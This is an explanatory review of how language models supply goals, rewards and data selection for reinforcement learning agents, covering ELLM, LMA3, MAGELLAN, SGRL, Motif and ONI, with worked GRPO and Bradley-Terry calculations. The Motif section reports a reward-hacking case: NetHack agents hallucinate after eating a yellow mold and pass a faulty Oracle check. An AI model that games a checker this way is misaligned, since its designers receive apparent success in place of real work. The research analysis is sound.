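# Language models as a source and filter of training data for reinforcement learning agents

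## What does a reinforcement learning agent learn from, and which parts can a language model supply?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The method has produced game-playing programs and robot controllers. More recently, it has become a standard way to improve reasoning and multi-step work in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

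An agent needs a lot of practice, and practice in a real environment is slow and often expensive. Researchers therefore use language models to supply part of it: goals, rewards, tasks and environments, predictions of what the agent's actions would lead to, and judgements about which data to keep. Errors in what the model supplies carry over into what the agent learns.

### The parts of the loop

*Door Key*, a small puzzle in Farama's open-source MiniGrid collection, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. An agent in a grid of squares must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. The environment is the program that stores the grid and computes what each action does. At every step it gives the agent an observation, which here consists of a 7-by-7 patch of nearby squares, the direction the agent faces and the written instruction. The agent responds with an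 action: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, or toggle, which opens the door.

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given what the agent has observed, it assigns a probability to each possible action, and training changes those probabilities. The reward is a number that measures success. *Door Key* gives 0 for a failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed) for a success, so under a limit of 100 steps an agent that finishes in 20 earns 0.82 and one that needs 80 earns 0.28. One complete attempt, from the starting position to the goal or the step limit, is a rollout. (Many papers write "episode" or "trajectory" for the same thing.)

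Training aims to maximize the agent's expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37.

Sample efficiency is how much performance an agent gains per interaction with the real environment. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measures it by the smallest number of rollouts after which an agent succeeds 99% of the time.

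### Why practice costs so much

*Door Key* gives no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. A reward like this, which is zero almost everywhere, is called sparse. An untrained policy moves more or less at random and nearly all its rollouts score 0, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish a rollout that reached the door from one that spun in a corner. If the shortest solution takes 12 actions and the policy picks at random among the five useful ones, it will produce that exact sequence about once in 244 million attempts. Less direct routes also work, so the real odds are better, but they worsen quickly as the solution gets longer. When a rollout does succeed, the algorithm must still determine which of its many actions led to the reward, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

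In *BabyAI*, a learning agent needed roughly 16,000 to 17,000 rollouts to master an easy level, walking to a red ball among grey boxes, which takes a scripted expert about six steps. Putting one object next to another takes the expert about 12 steps, and the agent needed between 2.2 and 2.7 million rollouts to master it. Running this many rollouts is practical only because MiniGrid runs at more than 3,000 frames per second on a laptop.

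Robots cannot collect experience that quickly. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, logged every attempt by a cheap robot arm that moved a cube into a tray and back again. An attempt could last 48 seconds, and each one wore the motors a little. Some ended with the cube out of reach, so a person had to step in. Failures took up 27% of execution time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another, though the sample was only five short sessions. At 48 seconds each, 2.2 million attempts would take a single arm more than three years. Random exploration also strains hardware, and *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot for this kind of research, notes that motors and gearboxes have to tolerate it. For these reasons, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends algorithms that reuse old data for real robots, and reserves those that constantly need new samples for simulation,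 where samples are easy to generate.

Live websites pose other problems. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that pages change, which makes rewards noisy or false. Some actions, such as deleting an item, are irreversible, and most sites offer no reliable way to return to the starting state.

Software can at least be reset, but every rollout of a coding agent needs its own isolated copy of a project. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) trained on batches of 16 tasks with eight rollouts each, which meant 128 separate environments for a single update of the model. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured 23 to 43 seconds of environment overhead per 150-action rollout, depending on the hosting method. Over a million rollouts that comes to between 6,495 and 11,811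 worker-hours, before any computation by the model itself. (The authors work at Daytona, a sandbox company, and have an interest in the subject.)

A full rollout takes far longer than its overhead, such as scoring the result. In *Dockerless* (2026), a coding agent's rollout took 2,308 seconds on average, about 38 minutes, and scoring added only 41 to 180 seconds. The set-ups differ, so the times can't be subtracted exactly, but they suggest that reducing the environment's overhead would save only part of the time, because the agent still has to produce a long series of actions. Rollouts also took up most of a training run in *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trained agents to operate a desktop computer. It kept 2,000 virtual machines available, and the run took about five days and 23,040 GPU-hours.

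### How a reward changes the policy

Most methods in this field are based on the policy gradient. They run the current policy, measure the reward from each rollout, and adjust the policy's parameters so that actions in better-than-expected rollouts become more probable and actions in worse-than-expected ones become less probable. This requires a baseline for the expected reward, because a score of 0.8 is poor if every rollout earns between 0.8 and 0.9. The advantage is the amount by which an action or rollout beat the baseline, negative if it did worse, and it determines the direction and strength of the update.

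An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. For a language model this second network is typically about as large as the policy, which is a heavy burden on memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network. GRPO runs the policy several times on the same task and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

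A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) that the model produced in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. This is a blunt form of credit assignment. A pointless detour in a successful rollout gets the same encouragement as the step that picked up the key. Across many rollouts the detours should average out, since they turn up in failures too.

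If two of eight rollouts of the key-and-door task succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. This calculation divides by *G* in the standard deviation, as in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Dividing by *G* − 1, which is also common, would give +1.62 and −0.54.

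The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the push depends on the company a rollout keeps:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both get advantages that are large in magnitude. Because the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group, one wrong reward also changes the advantages of the rollouts whose rewards were right.

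In the top and bottom rows, all eight rewards are equal, so every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With zero advantage there is no gradient, so the policy learns nothing and the computation for all eight rollouts is wasted. This is another form of the sparse reward problem. If a policy solves a task 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain only failures. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups will have eight equal rewards.

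*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and university partners, samples 16 rollouts per problem, discards the uniform groups, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This filter was the last addition to the recipe, and it raised the trained model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points. Tasks of middling difficulty are thus much more useful to a GRPO learner than very easy or very hard ones, so training needs a way to find them.

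### Where a language model can enter

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses of language models in reinforcement learning into four roles: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. For training data, it is more convenient to classify these uses by what the model supplies, because each contribution replaces something that used to come from people or the real environment.

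- Goals. The model proposes things worth attempting, such as "pick up the key", where the agent would otherwise explore at random or follow a designer's list.
- Rewards. A score from the model, or a scoring program that it writes, stands in for a hand-written reward function or a human rater.
- Tasks and environments. Engineers normally build practice environments by hand. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 of them as ordinary code backed by databases. Researchers call such an environment executable, since running code computes its responses.
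- Simulated consequences. Given the history so far and the agent's latest action, the model predicts the next observation, and sometimes the reward. A language model in this role is a text world model, and it replaces the website or program itself.
- Selection of data. The model decides which tasks, labels or rollouts are sound enough to train on, a job that would otherwise fall to human reviewers or to a fixed rule like *DAPO*'s.

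Systems often combine several of these. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) uses language models to produce the tasks, tools, simulated environment and grading criteria. Chen and colleagues use one model to predict the next state, assign the reward and generate harder variants of tasks. Such combinations need the least interaction with the real environment, so they also offer the fewest chances to correct mistakes against it.

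In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) replaced only the reward in the key-and-door puzzle. They asked a language model which of two observations showed more progress, and trained a reward function on its answers. This reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps that a similar agent needed with only the +1 reward for reaching the goal.

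### Two kinds of learner

The learner in that experiment was not itself a language model. Small networks trained in games or robot simulators start with no knowledge of keys or doors, and the smaller of the two *BabyAI* networks had a memory of just 128 units. When the learner is a network of this kind, a separate language model supplies general knowledge during training, and the network can usually run without it afterwards.

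Klissarov and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to choose actions directly and compared it with agents trained on rewards from smaller open models. GPT-4o kept up only on a set of web tasks whose actions are close to ordinary language. It did poorly in the game NetHack, in the word puzzle Wordle and in simulated robot control. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so the size of that gap is out of date. But a model can still recognise progress without being able to produce the motor commands that achieve it, and a small network needs much less compute at every step.

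The other kind of learner is itself a language model. Its policy is the model's own parameters, its observations are text such as web pages or error messages (or screenshots), and its actions are words, clicks or commands. It already has general knowledge, such as what a key is for, but it is unreliable over long tasks. The model that generates its training data may be the same model or a close relative. An adviser with more knowledge than the learner provides new information, but a model that writes its own tasks and grades its own work provides much less, unless there is an outside check such as running a program. Such a model is also likely to make the same errors as generator and as learner. Repeating the process over generations adds the risk of model collapse, a gradual loss of accuracy and variety.

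### Learning from a model's rewards is not imitating its text

A stronger language model could also help a weaker one in a simpler way, by writing good solutions for it to copy. This is called imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares its training objective with that of reinforcement learning. Imitation raises the probability of each output *y* that the teacher wrote. Reinforcement learning samples *y* from the learner's own policy and multiplies the update by the advantage, which is negative for bad outputs and so lowers their probability.

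A teacher that only gives rewards has a narrower influence than one that gives demonstrations, because it contributes one number per rollout and the learner generates all the text. A demonstration can show the learner a solution it would never have found, whereas a reward can only strengthen something the learner has already tried. The learner picks up a demonstration's flaws directly, while a flawed reward leads it to search for whatever scores well, which may be behaviour no teacher would have written down.

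Reinforcement learning seems to erase less of what a model already knows than imitation does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods reached equal performance on the new task, imitation had erased more of the old skills. With either method, the further a model had moved from its starting point, measured on the new task, the more it forgot. In a toy problem where they could compute the closest correct solution, imitating that solution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) traces reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to training on the model's own fresh outputs. A model forgot severely when it imitated samples taken once from its initial version, but forgot less when the samples were renewed at the start of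 each pass through the data.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that unequal data explained much of the gap behind the popular summary that reinforcement learning generalises and imitation memorises. Their reinforcement learner, trained on mathematics, saw eight rollouts per problem, while the imitator saw one correct solution and did worse on reasoning outside mathematics. When they gave the imitator as many rollouts as the reinforcement learner, about 138,000 including some 98,000 with wrong answers, it generalised about as well, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better. I would not read this as a case for skipping reinforcement learning, because 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with it.

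## Can a language model tell an agent which goals to try?

A common remedy for sparse rewards is a bonus for novelty. Random Network Distillation (RND), for example, trains one network to predict the output of a second, random network, and rewards the agent wherever the prediction is poor, since a poor prediction suggests an unfamiliar situation. But a large world contains endless new things that don't help the agent learn anything useful. A television showing static never repeats itself, so an agent rewarded for novelty can spend its training watching it. In a simulated house, the agent could keep rearranging the furniture and earn a bonus for every new arrangement.

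When people explore, they expect keys to open doors and ladders to lead somewhere before they have touched either. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tried to get this kind of knowledge from a language model. Their method, ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), rewards an agent for reaching goals that the model suggests, and most later work on goal suggestion builds on it.

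### From a suggestion to a reward

The language model reads only text, so ELLM needs a state captioner, a program that turns the agent's observation into a sentence. In the game Crafter, the caption lists what is in view, what the agent is facing and what it carries. ELLM's prompt contains this caption, the available verbs, two worked examples and a question about what the player should do. The model (Codex, an early OpenAI model for code) outputs a short list of goals, such as "drink water" and "attack cow".

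The agent then acts, and a second captioner describes what it just did. SentenceBERT, a small language model that turns sentences into vectors, encodes this caption *c* and each suggested goal *g*. ELLM compares them by cosine similarity:

sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) ÷ (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

where E is the encoder. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The reward is the highest similarity between the caption and any of the current goals, provided that it exceeds a threshold T. Below the threshold the reward is 0. An agent that drinks while "drink water" is on the list thus earns 1, because the caption and the goal are identical.

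ELLM also drops any goal that the agent has already met in the same rollout. In a test without this rule, the agent repeated a handful of easy goals and explored little else.

### What the agents learned in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and many of them require others first. Du and colleagues trained agents there without any reward from the game itself. They sorted the model's suggestions into four kinds, and did the same for the goals that actually produced rewards:

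| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Impossible suggestions did little harm, since an agent can't complete them and so is never rewarded for them. Nonsensical suggestions were worse, because ELLM counted a goal as met if the agent tried the named action in front of the named object. An agent was therefore rewarded for "mining" grass, even though this achieved nothing. Nearly a third of rewarded goals were of this kind.

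The agents nevertheless unlocked about 6 achievements per rollout. An oracle that rewarded every sensible goal and no others reached about 9, and novelty-based methods stayed below 3. Part of the gap to the oracle arose because Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe. The agent needs one to mine stone, and it needs stone to reach iron and diamonds. Leaving out a goal like this can block every later goal that depends on it, which is worse than the practice wasted on a bad suggestion.

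The set-up favored ELLM more than ordinary Crafter would have. The original game has 17 actions, including a single "do" that drinks when the agent faces water and attacks when it faces a zombie. Du and colleagues replaced it with specific combinations of verb and noun, for 260 actions in all, many of them absurd, such as drinking a furnace. They argued fairly that the all-purpose "do" already contains a designer's knowledge, but the larger action space also gives agents more useless actions to try, which a language model is good at avoiding. One of the novelty methods in the comparison rewarded agents for absurd actions as well as sensible ones.

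The captioners also helped. The state captioner read the simulator's internal map, and the transition captioner repeated the name of the action, so goals, actions and captions shared one vocabulary and were easy to match. A harder test used a captioner trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It missed 11% of achievements on average, and missed chopping grass every time because people had described that action by its result, collecting a sapling. False rewards were common where two achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". Exploration got worse but remained fairly good, though the experiment had only three runs.

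The prompt may also have made the task easier, because its worked examples contained 6 of the 10 sensible goals for which the agents ever received rewards. With another prompt that had just two example goals and more general instructions, sensible suggestions fell to 34.1% and impossible ones rose to 24.5%, yet the agents explored about as well as before. ELLM can evidently work despite many bad suggestions if there are enough useful ones.

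### Tidying a house, and later tasks

Housekeep is a simulated home in which a robot must put misplaced objects where people would keep them. The robot acts through low-level movements such as turning, stepping forward and picking up. Du and colleagues used four one-room scenes with five misplaced objects each. They asked a language model whether each object belonged in each place.

The model rejected wrong places 88% to 94% of the time. It recognised right places about 86% and 88% of the time in the first two scenes, but 50% and 67% in the other two. During pretraining, ELLM had higher success than the novelty methods in three of the four scenes, and success was much higher in the first two, where the model's answers were more accurate. Some of the model's "errors" were matters of taste, such as putting a vase on the living room table, which didn't match the crowdsourced answer key.

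This kind of exploration is meant to prepare agents for later tasks. In Housekeep, agents trained with ELLM matched or beat the others when they went on to learn from the true reward. In Crafter, continuing to train the same agent on a new task worked badly for every method, and agents often forgot even how to walk up to objects. Training a fresh agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the old policy worked better. With this approach, ELLM was the only method to make some progress on all seven test tasks, though results varied widely from run to run. As extra help, its strongest version received the sequence of subgoals for each task.

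### Describing what the agent has already done

ELLM can reward only goals that its captioner can describe and that are visible in a single step. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMA3, a system that removes both limits. Its agent is autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, and acts in a text-only kitchen called CookingWorld for 25 steps at a time. The system uses ChatGPT for three tasks.

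As a relabeler, it reads a finished rollout and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was pursuing them. A failed attempt to cook a potato may still contain a successful attempt to open the fridge, and relabeling turns it into a usable example of that. As a goal generator, ChatGPT combines two to four goals that the agent has already mastered into a more ambitious one. It also judges whether each goal was met. (Other methods, such as Motif, drop the goals and keep only the model's judgement.)

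In 10,000 rollouts, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, many of them presumably close variants. The goals included cooking two red ingredients and tidying the knife into the cutlery drawer. Colas and colleagues also wrote a list of 69 goals that a person might care about, which the system never saw. When they searched the agents' stored action sequences with an exact detector, they found solutions to 98% of these goals.

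Describing past behaviour seems to have helped much more than inventing new goals. A version without the goal generator also covered 98% of the list, and adding the generator increased the variety of goals only slightly. Using more abstract examples in the relabeler's prompt made a larger and lasting difference. The kitchen setting may partly explain the generator's small effect, since nearly all of its ambitious goals were recipes.

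The learner in LMA3 was very simple. Because the kitchen was identical in every rollout, the agent stored the shortest action sequence it had found for each goal and replayed it. In a sample of 100 rollouts, ChatGPT's verdicts were wrong 9% of the time in each direction. One run cost about $240 in model calls, and the authors estimated that it would cost about $22,400 for the roughly one million rollouts a neural network would need to learn skills that carry over to new situations. Prices have fallen greatly since 2023, so these figures are out of date, but the number of calls is still a practical problem when the model has to read every rollout.

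### Using the agent's own progress to sort goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares two authors with LMA3, examines what to do when most goals can't be achieved. It trained a small language model to act in a text world with plants and animals, where 80% of the 25,000 goals were impossible. For instance, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because the lion eats animals that need plants, and the plants need water.

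A second copy of the model learns to predict the agent's chance of success on each goal, C(g), from recent successes and failures. The system then estimates learning progress as the absolute change in that prediction over a recent stretch of training:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The agent mostly practises goals in proportion to how much their estimated success rates have changed, with some goals chosen at random. The estimate stays near 0 for an impossible goal and near 1 for a mastered one, so the agent spends little time on either. Because a language model makes the estimates, a failure on one goal also lowers the estimate for goals with a similar meaning.

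MAGELLAN was the only method to reach at least 90% success on every category of possible goal without an expert grouping the goals first. A method with expert groupings learned faster, partly because all the impossible goals were in one group and it could ignore them together. The goals came from a fixed list, so the experiment shows how to choose among suggested goals but not how to generate good ones.

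### Fewer calls and better-informed planners

ELLM in its basic form queries the language model at every step. Du and colleagues calculated that, at 0.02 seconds per query, the queries for a run of 5 million steps would take 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. They avoided most of this time and expense by storing answers and reusing them when the same caption recurred.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, moved all the queries to before training. In one version of their method, the language model reads rollouts that an RND agent collected earlier and suggests goals for them, which go into a library. During training, the system looks up goals from similar situations and measures how close the agent's current state *s* comes to them. That closeness is the potential φ(s), and the agent receives an extra reward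 for each move from *s* to the next state *s′*:

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Added up over a rollout with discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and only −φ(s₀) remains, the potential of the starting state. The agent's actions cannot affect that term, so the best policy is the same with or without the extra reward. Foolish goals in the library can slow learning down, but they cannot make a foolish policy optimal. ELLM's bonuses carry no such guarantee.

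Another solution is to have the language model write a program that picks the goals. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SGRL that does this. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes a Python function that maps the current situation to a few goals with priorities, and revises the priorities every 2 million steps. A second model marks which actions are relevant to each goal, and the system blocks the rest for part of the training. Strict blocking helped at first but hurt later. An agent that could never take a blocked action was level with the flexible version at 5 million steps, but scored 38.5 against 43.9 at 10 million.

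The same group then trained a planner for the game. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from an open 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and trained it on 2 million pairs of plans, each with a suitable plan and a worse one. Both papers used Craftax-Classic, a much faster copy of Crafter.

Results in this game come in two forms. The reward is roughly the number of achievements per rollout. The score is a kind of geometric average of the success rates s₁ to s₂₂, in per cent:

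score = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1

This measure gives great weight to rare successes. Raising one achievement from 0% to 1% adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the sum, slightly more than raising another from 50% to 100%. After 5 million steps the results were as follows, where AdaRefiner is an ELLM-like method that revises its prompts in light of the agent's progress:

| Method | Score | Reward | Steps per second |
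|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no language model | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13,530 |
| ELLM | 28.4 | 12.2 | 90 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5 | 12.3 | 30 |
| SGRL | 33.8 | 13.0 | 1,850 |
| Planner before training | 26.7 | 11.8 | – |
| Planner after training | 34.9 | 14.0 | – |

Guidance raised scores substantially but rewards only modestly. Its main effect was that agents occasionally got further into the game. SGRL found its first diamond after about 3.7 million steps and the trained planner's agent after 3.4 million, whereas PPO found none in 5 million. ELLM had only a small lead over PPO with the game's ordinary 17 actions, although this version queried its model only once every 200 steps.

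The comparison changes when running time is counted. At the rates in the table, 5 million steps take PPO about 6 minutes, SGRL 45 minutes and ELLM more than 15 hours. PPO could run about 37 million steps in SGRL's 45 minutes. Goal suggestions are therefore hard to justify in a simulator this fast, unless the calls are very rare. The delay would hardly matter on a robot arm, where a single attempt can last 48 seconds.

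### Stronger rivals and unfamiliar worlds

The PPO agent in that table is fairly plain. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave a PPO agent a larger network and a small memory. After only 1 million steps of Craftax-Classic, it earned 55.5% of the maximum reward, or about 12.2 achievements, as many as ELLM's agent had after 5 million. Training took 15 minutes on one GPU. A second agent, which also practised inside a model of the game that it had learned from its own experience, reached 67.4%, or about 14.8 achievements, more than any guided agent in the table. Its score of 27.9 was below SGRL's, but it used a fifth of the steps.

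So the guided methods are not more sample-efficient than the best agents without a language model, at least on reward. They may still be better at reaching rare, deep achievements. The two approaches could also be combined by giving a stronger agent goals suggested by a language model.

The planner's knowledge of the game matters a great deal. SGRL's prompt lists every achievement and the materials for every tool. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) went further in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, giving a language model the research paper that introduced Crafter and part of the game's code. The model turned these into a graph of subgoals and their prerequisites, and three more models used the graph to propose, criticise and revise plans. After 1 million steps of Crafter, the agent scored 17.6, against 14.9 for a well-built PPO agent. Without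 the information about the game, its score dropped to 13.1, which eliminated the advantage over PPO, but the runs varied enough that this is only weak evidence that an uninformed planner makes the agent worse than PPO.

Even that test does not show what happens in a truly unfamiliar world, because Crafter closely resembles Minecraft, which people have written a great deal about. The 2026 experiment also gives reason for doubt, since the agent with an untrained planner did scarcely better than plain PPO. Training the planner fixed this, but the examples came from 90 million additional game steps, 18 times as many as the 5 million in the comparison. For 30 million of them, the agent started with an iron pickaxe in its inventory.

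## Can a language model's judgement serve as the reward?

Judging events is easier for a language model than suggesting goals, because it doesn't have to come up with the useful goals in advance. Given descriptions of two events in a game, a model can often pick the better one, even if it would never have proposed either as a goal. Researchers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward function to them.

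### From comparisons to a number

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each event, while a comparison gives only an order. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every event a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring event a to event b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) ÷ (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

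A small neural network, the reward model, computes the scores. Training adjusts it to make the language model's choices as probable as possible by minimising −ln P for each choice.

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to "You find a hidden passage" and −0.8 to "It's solid stone". The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the language model prefers the passage is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. If the language model chose the passage, the loss is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13 and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If it chose the stone, the loss is −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13 and training pushes the scores towards each other, about seven times as hard. An answer of "neither" counts as half a choice for each, which also pulls the scores together.

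Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. A designer has to fix it before using the scores as rewards.

### Motif in NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and a new map for every game. The game prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", on 10% to 20% of screens, and Motif uses these messages as captions. The judge was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its prompt was to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse two messages, and then choose the better one or neither. It labelled 500,000 pairs before the agent's training began, so only the small reward model had to run during play.

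The scores then went through some processing. Klissarov and colleagues shifted and scaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set everything below the median to 0 to remove noise. They also divided each reward by the cube of N, the number of times the message had appeared in the current game:

reward = r(message) ÷ N³ if r(message) is above the threshold, otherwise 0

An agent thus receives an eighth of the first reward when a message appears a second time, and a twenty-seventh the third time. However often the agent repeats an event, its total reward for that event stays below about 1.21 times the first reward. Without this division, agents looped endlessly, trying to use weapons and armour that their available actions did not let them use.

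Agents trained only on the judge's reward ended up with a higher game score than agents trained on the score. Training on the sum of the two rewards worked better still. The score-trained agents rushed downstairs, because new levels bring points, and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Agents trained on the judge's reward fought more, gained experience and lived longer. The judge's reward also favoured events whose benefit comes later. For example, "The door opens." was among the highest-ranked messages, although opening a door earns no points. Rewarding such events early makes credit assignment easier.

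The judge's reward also discouraged some behaviour that the score encourages. Killing the player's own pet earns points, and agents trained on the score did it in 99.4% of games. Motif's agents did it in 33.4%, with large differences between runs.

The judge's reward depended more on the score than this comparison suggests. The messages came from agents that had trained for a billion steps to maximise the score, and the standard prompt told the judge to favour a high score, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold. Results were still good when the prompt left out these hints, but clearly worse.

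Changing the prompt also changed what the agents did. They collected 106% more gold when the prompt included an instruction to prefer it than with the hint-free prompt. An instruction to prefer combat raised kills by 150%, and the resulting reward function began to favour attacks on the pet.

### The oracle that the agent hallucinated

In NetHack's oracle task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Motif added the judge's reward to the task reward, and its agents succeeded about 30% of the time.

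Klissarov and colleagues looked at the games and found that the agents almost never left the first level. An agent would survive for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse, which makes a player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The environment checked only what a nearby character appeared to be, so it recorded a success.

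The paper calls this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour lead to unwanted behaviour when combined. The judge's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and the agent received the task reward for anything that looked like the Oracle. The agent learned the trick only when it was trained on both rewards.

However, there is little evidence for the "separately" part. Agents with only the task reward made no progress, so they had no chance to discover the loophole. A skilled agent trained some other way might have found it too. The potential-based rewards described earlier would not have prevented the trick either, because they preserve whatever policy is best under the task reward, and the trick earned that reward in full. After the check was changed so that a hallucinating agent could not pass, Motif still reached the Oracle in some games,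 though less often.

Rewording the prompt removed the behaviour. The new prompt used the word "messages" instead of "descriptions", included a request for comments on uncertainty, and mentioned improvement towards the goal. Its meaning was otherwise nearly the same, but agents trained on the resulting reward went down into the dungeon to look for the Oracle. The two prompts led to about the same performance on the ordinary score task, so a designer who tested the wording only on that task would not have seen that it could change an agent's whole strategy on another.

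### Learning the reward during training

Motif needs a varied collection of messages before it can start. Agents that were learning from the score played for a billion steps to gather one, which is awkward for a method intended for environments without a usable reward. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Their system, ONI, learns the policy and the reward at the same time.

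While the agent plays, ONI sends new messages to a language model on a separate machine and updates the reward as the labels come back, so the agent never waits for an answer. The agent takes 26,000 to 30,000 steps per second, far more than the language model can process, so Llama 3.1 8B labelled only about 810,000 messages in a run of 2 billion steps, or 0.04%.

Zheng and colleagues tried three forms of reward:

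- Retrieval stores a label for each message, "helpful" or "unhelpful", in a table. A message that isn't in the table yet earns 0.
- Classification trains a network to predict these labels, so it can also reward messages similar to the labelled ones.
- Ranking uses comparisons, as Motif does.

Classification matched Motif on the score task and on two tasks that required finding deeper staircases. It did worse only on the oracle task, which still had the faulty check. Ranking did no better than classification, even though it is the only one of the three methods that can give a rare treasure a higher reward than a few coins. This is probably because agents at this level see only the beginning of NetHack, where the same few messages recur. That would also explain why the simple table came close to the classifier. When the researchers kept just 1% of the labels, the table's performance collapsed,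 while the classifier still performed well.

In the same experiments, a version of ELLM performed nearly as well as Motif with much less computation. It used simple word vectors to measure how closely each message resembled a goal. But it could not distinguish an instruction to collect gold and avoid killing monsters from the opposite instruction, because both contain nearly the same words. The two resulting agents behaved almost identically, whereas ONI produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on combat. So a language model's understanding may add little when the aim is simply to make progress, but much more when the instruction has conditions.

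### Judging compared with acting

Klissarov and colleagues, who compared judging with acting in 2024, also investigated why GPT-4o chose actions so poorly in most domains. They gave it an observation and an action, and asked which of two next observations was the real one. In a second test, they showed it two successive observations and asked which action connected them. GPT-4o did fairly poorly on both tests, which may explain much of the problem, since an agent needs to know how actions change what it observes in order to act.

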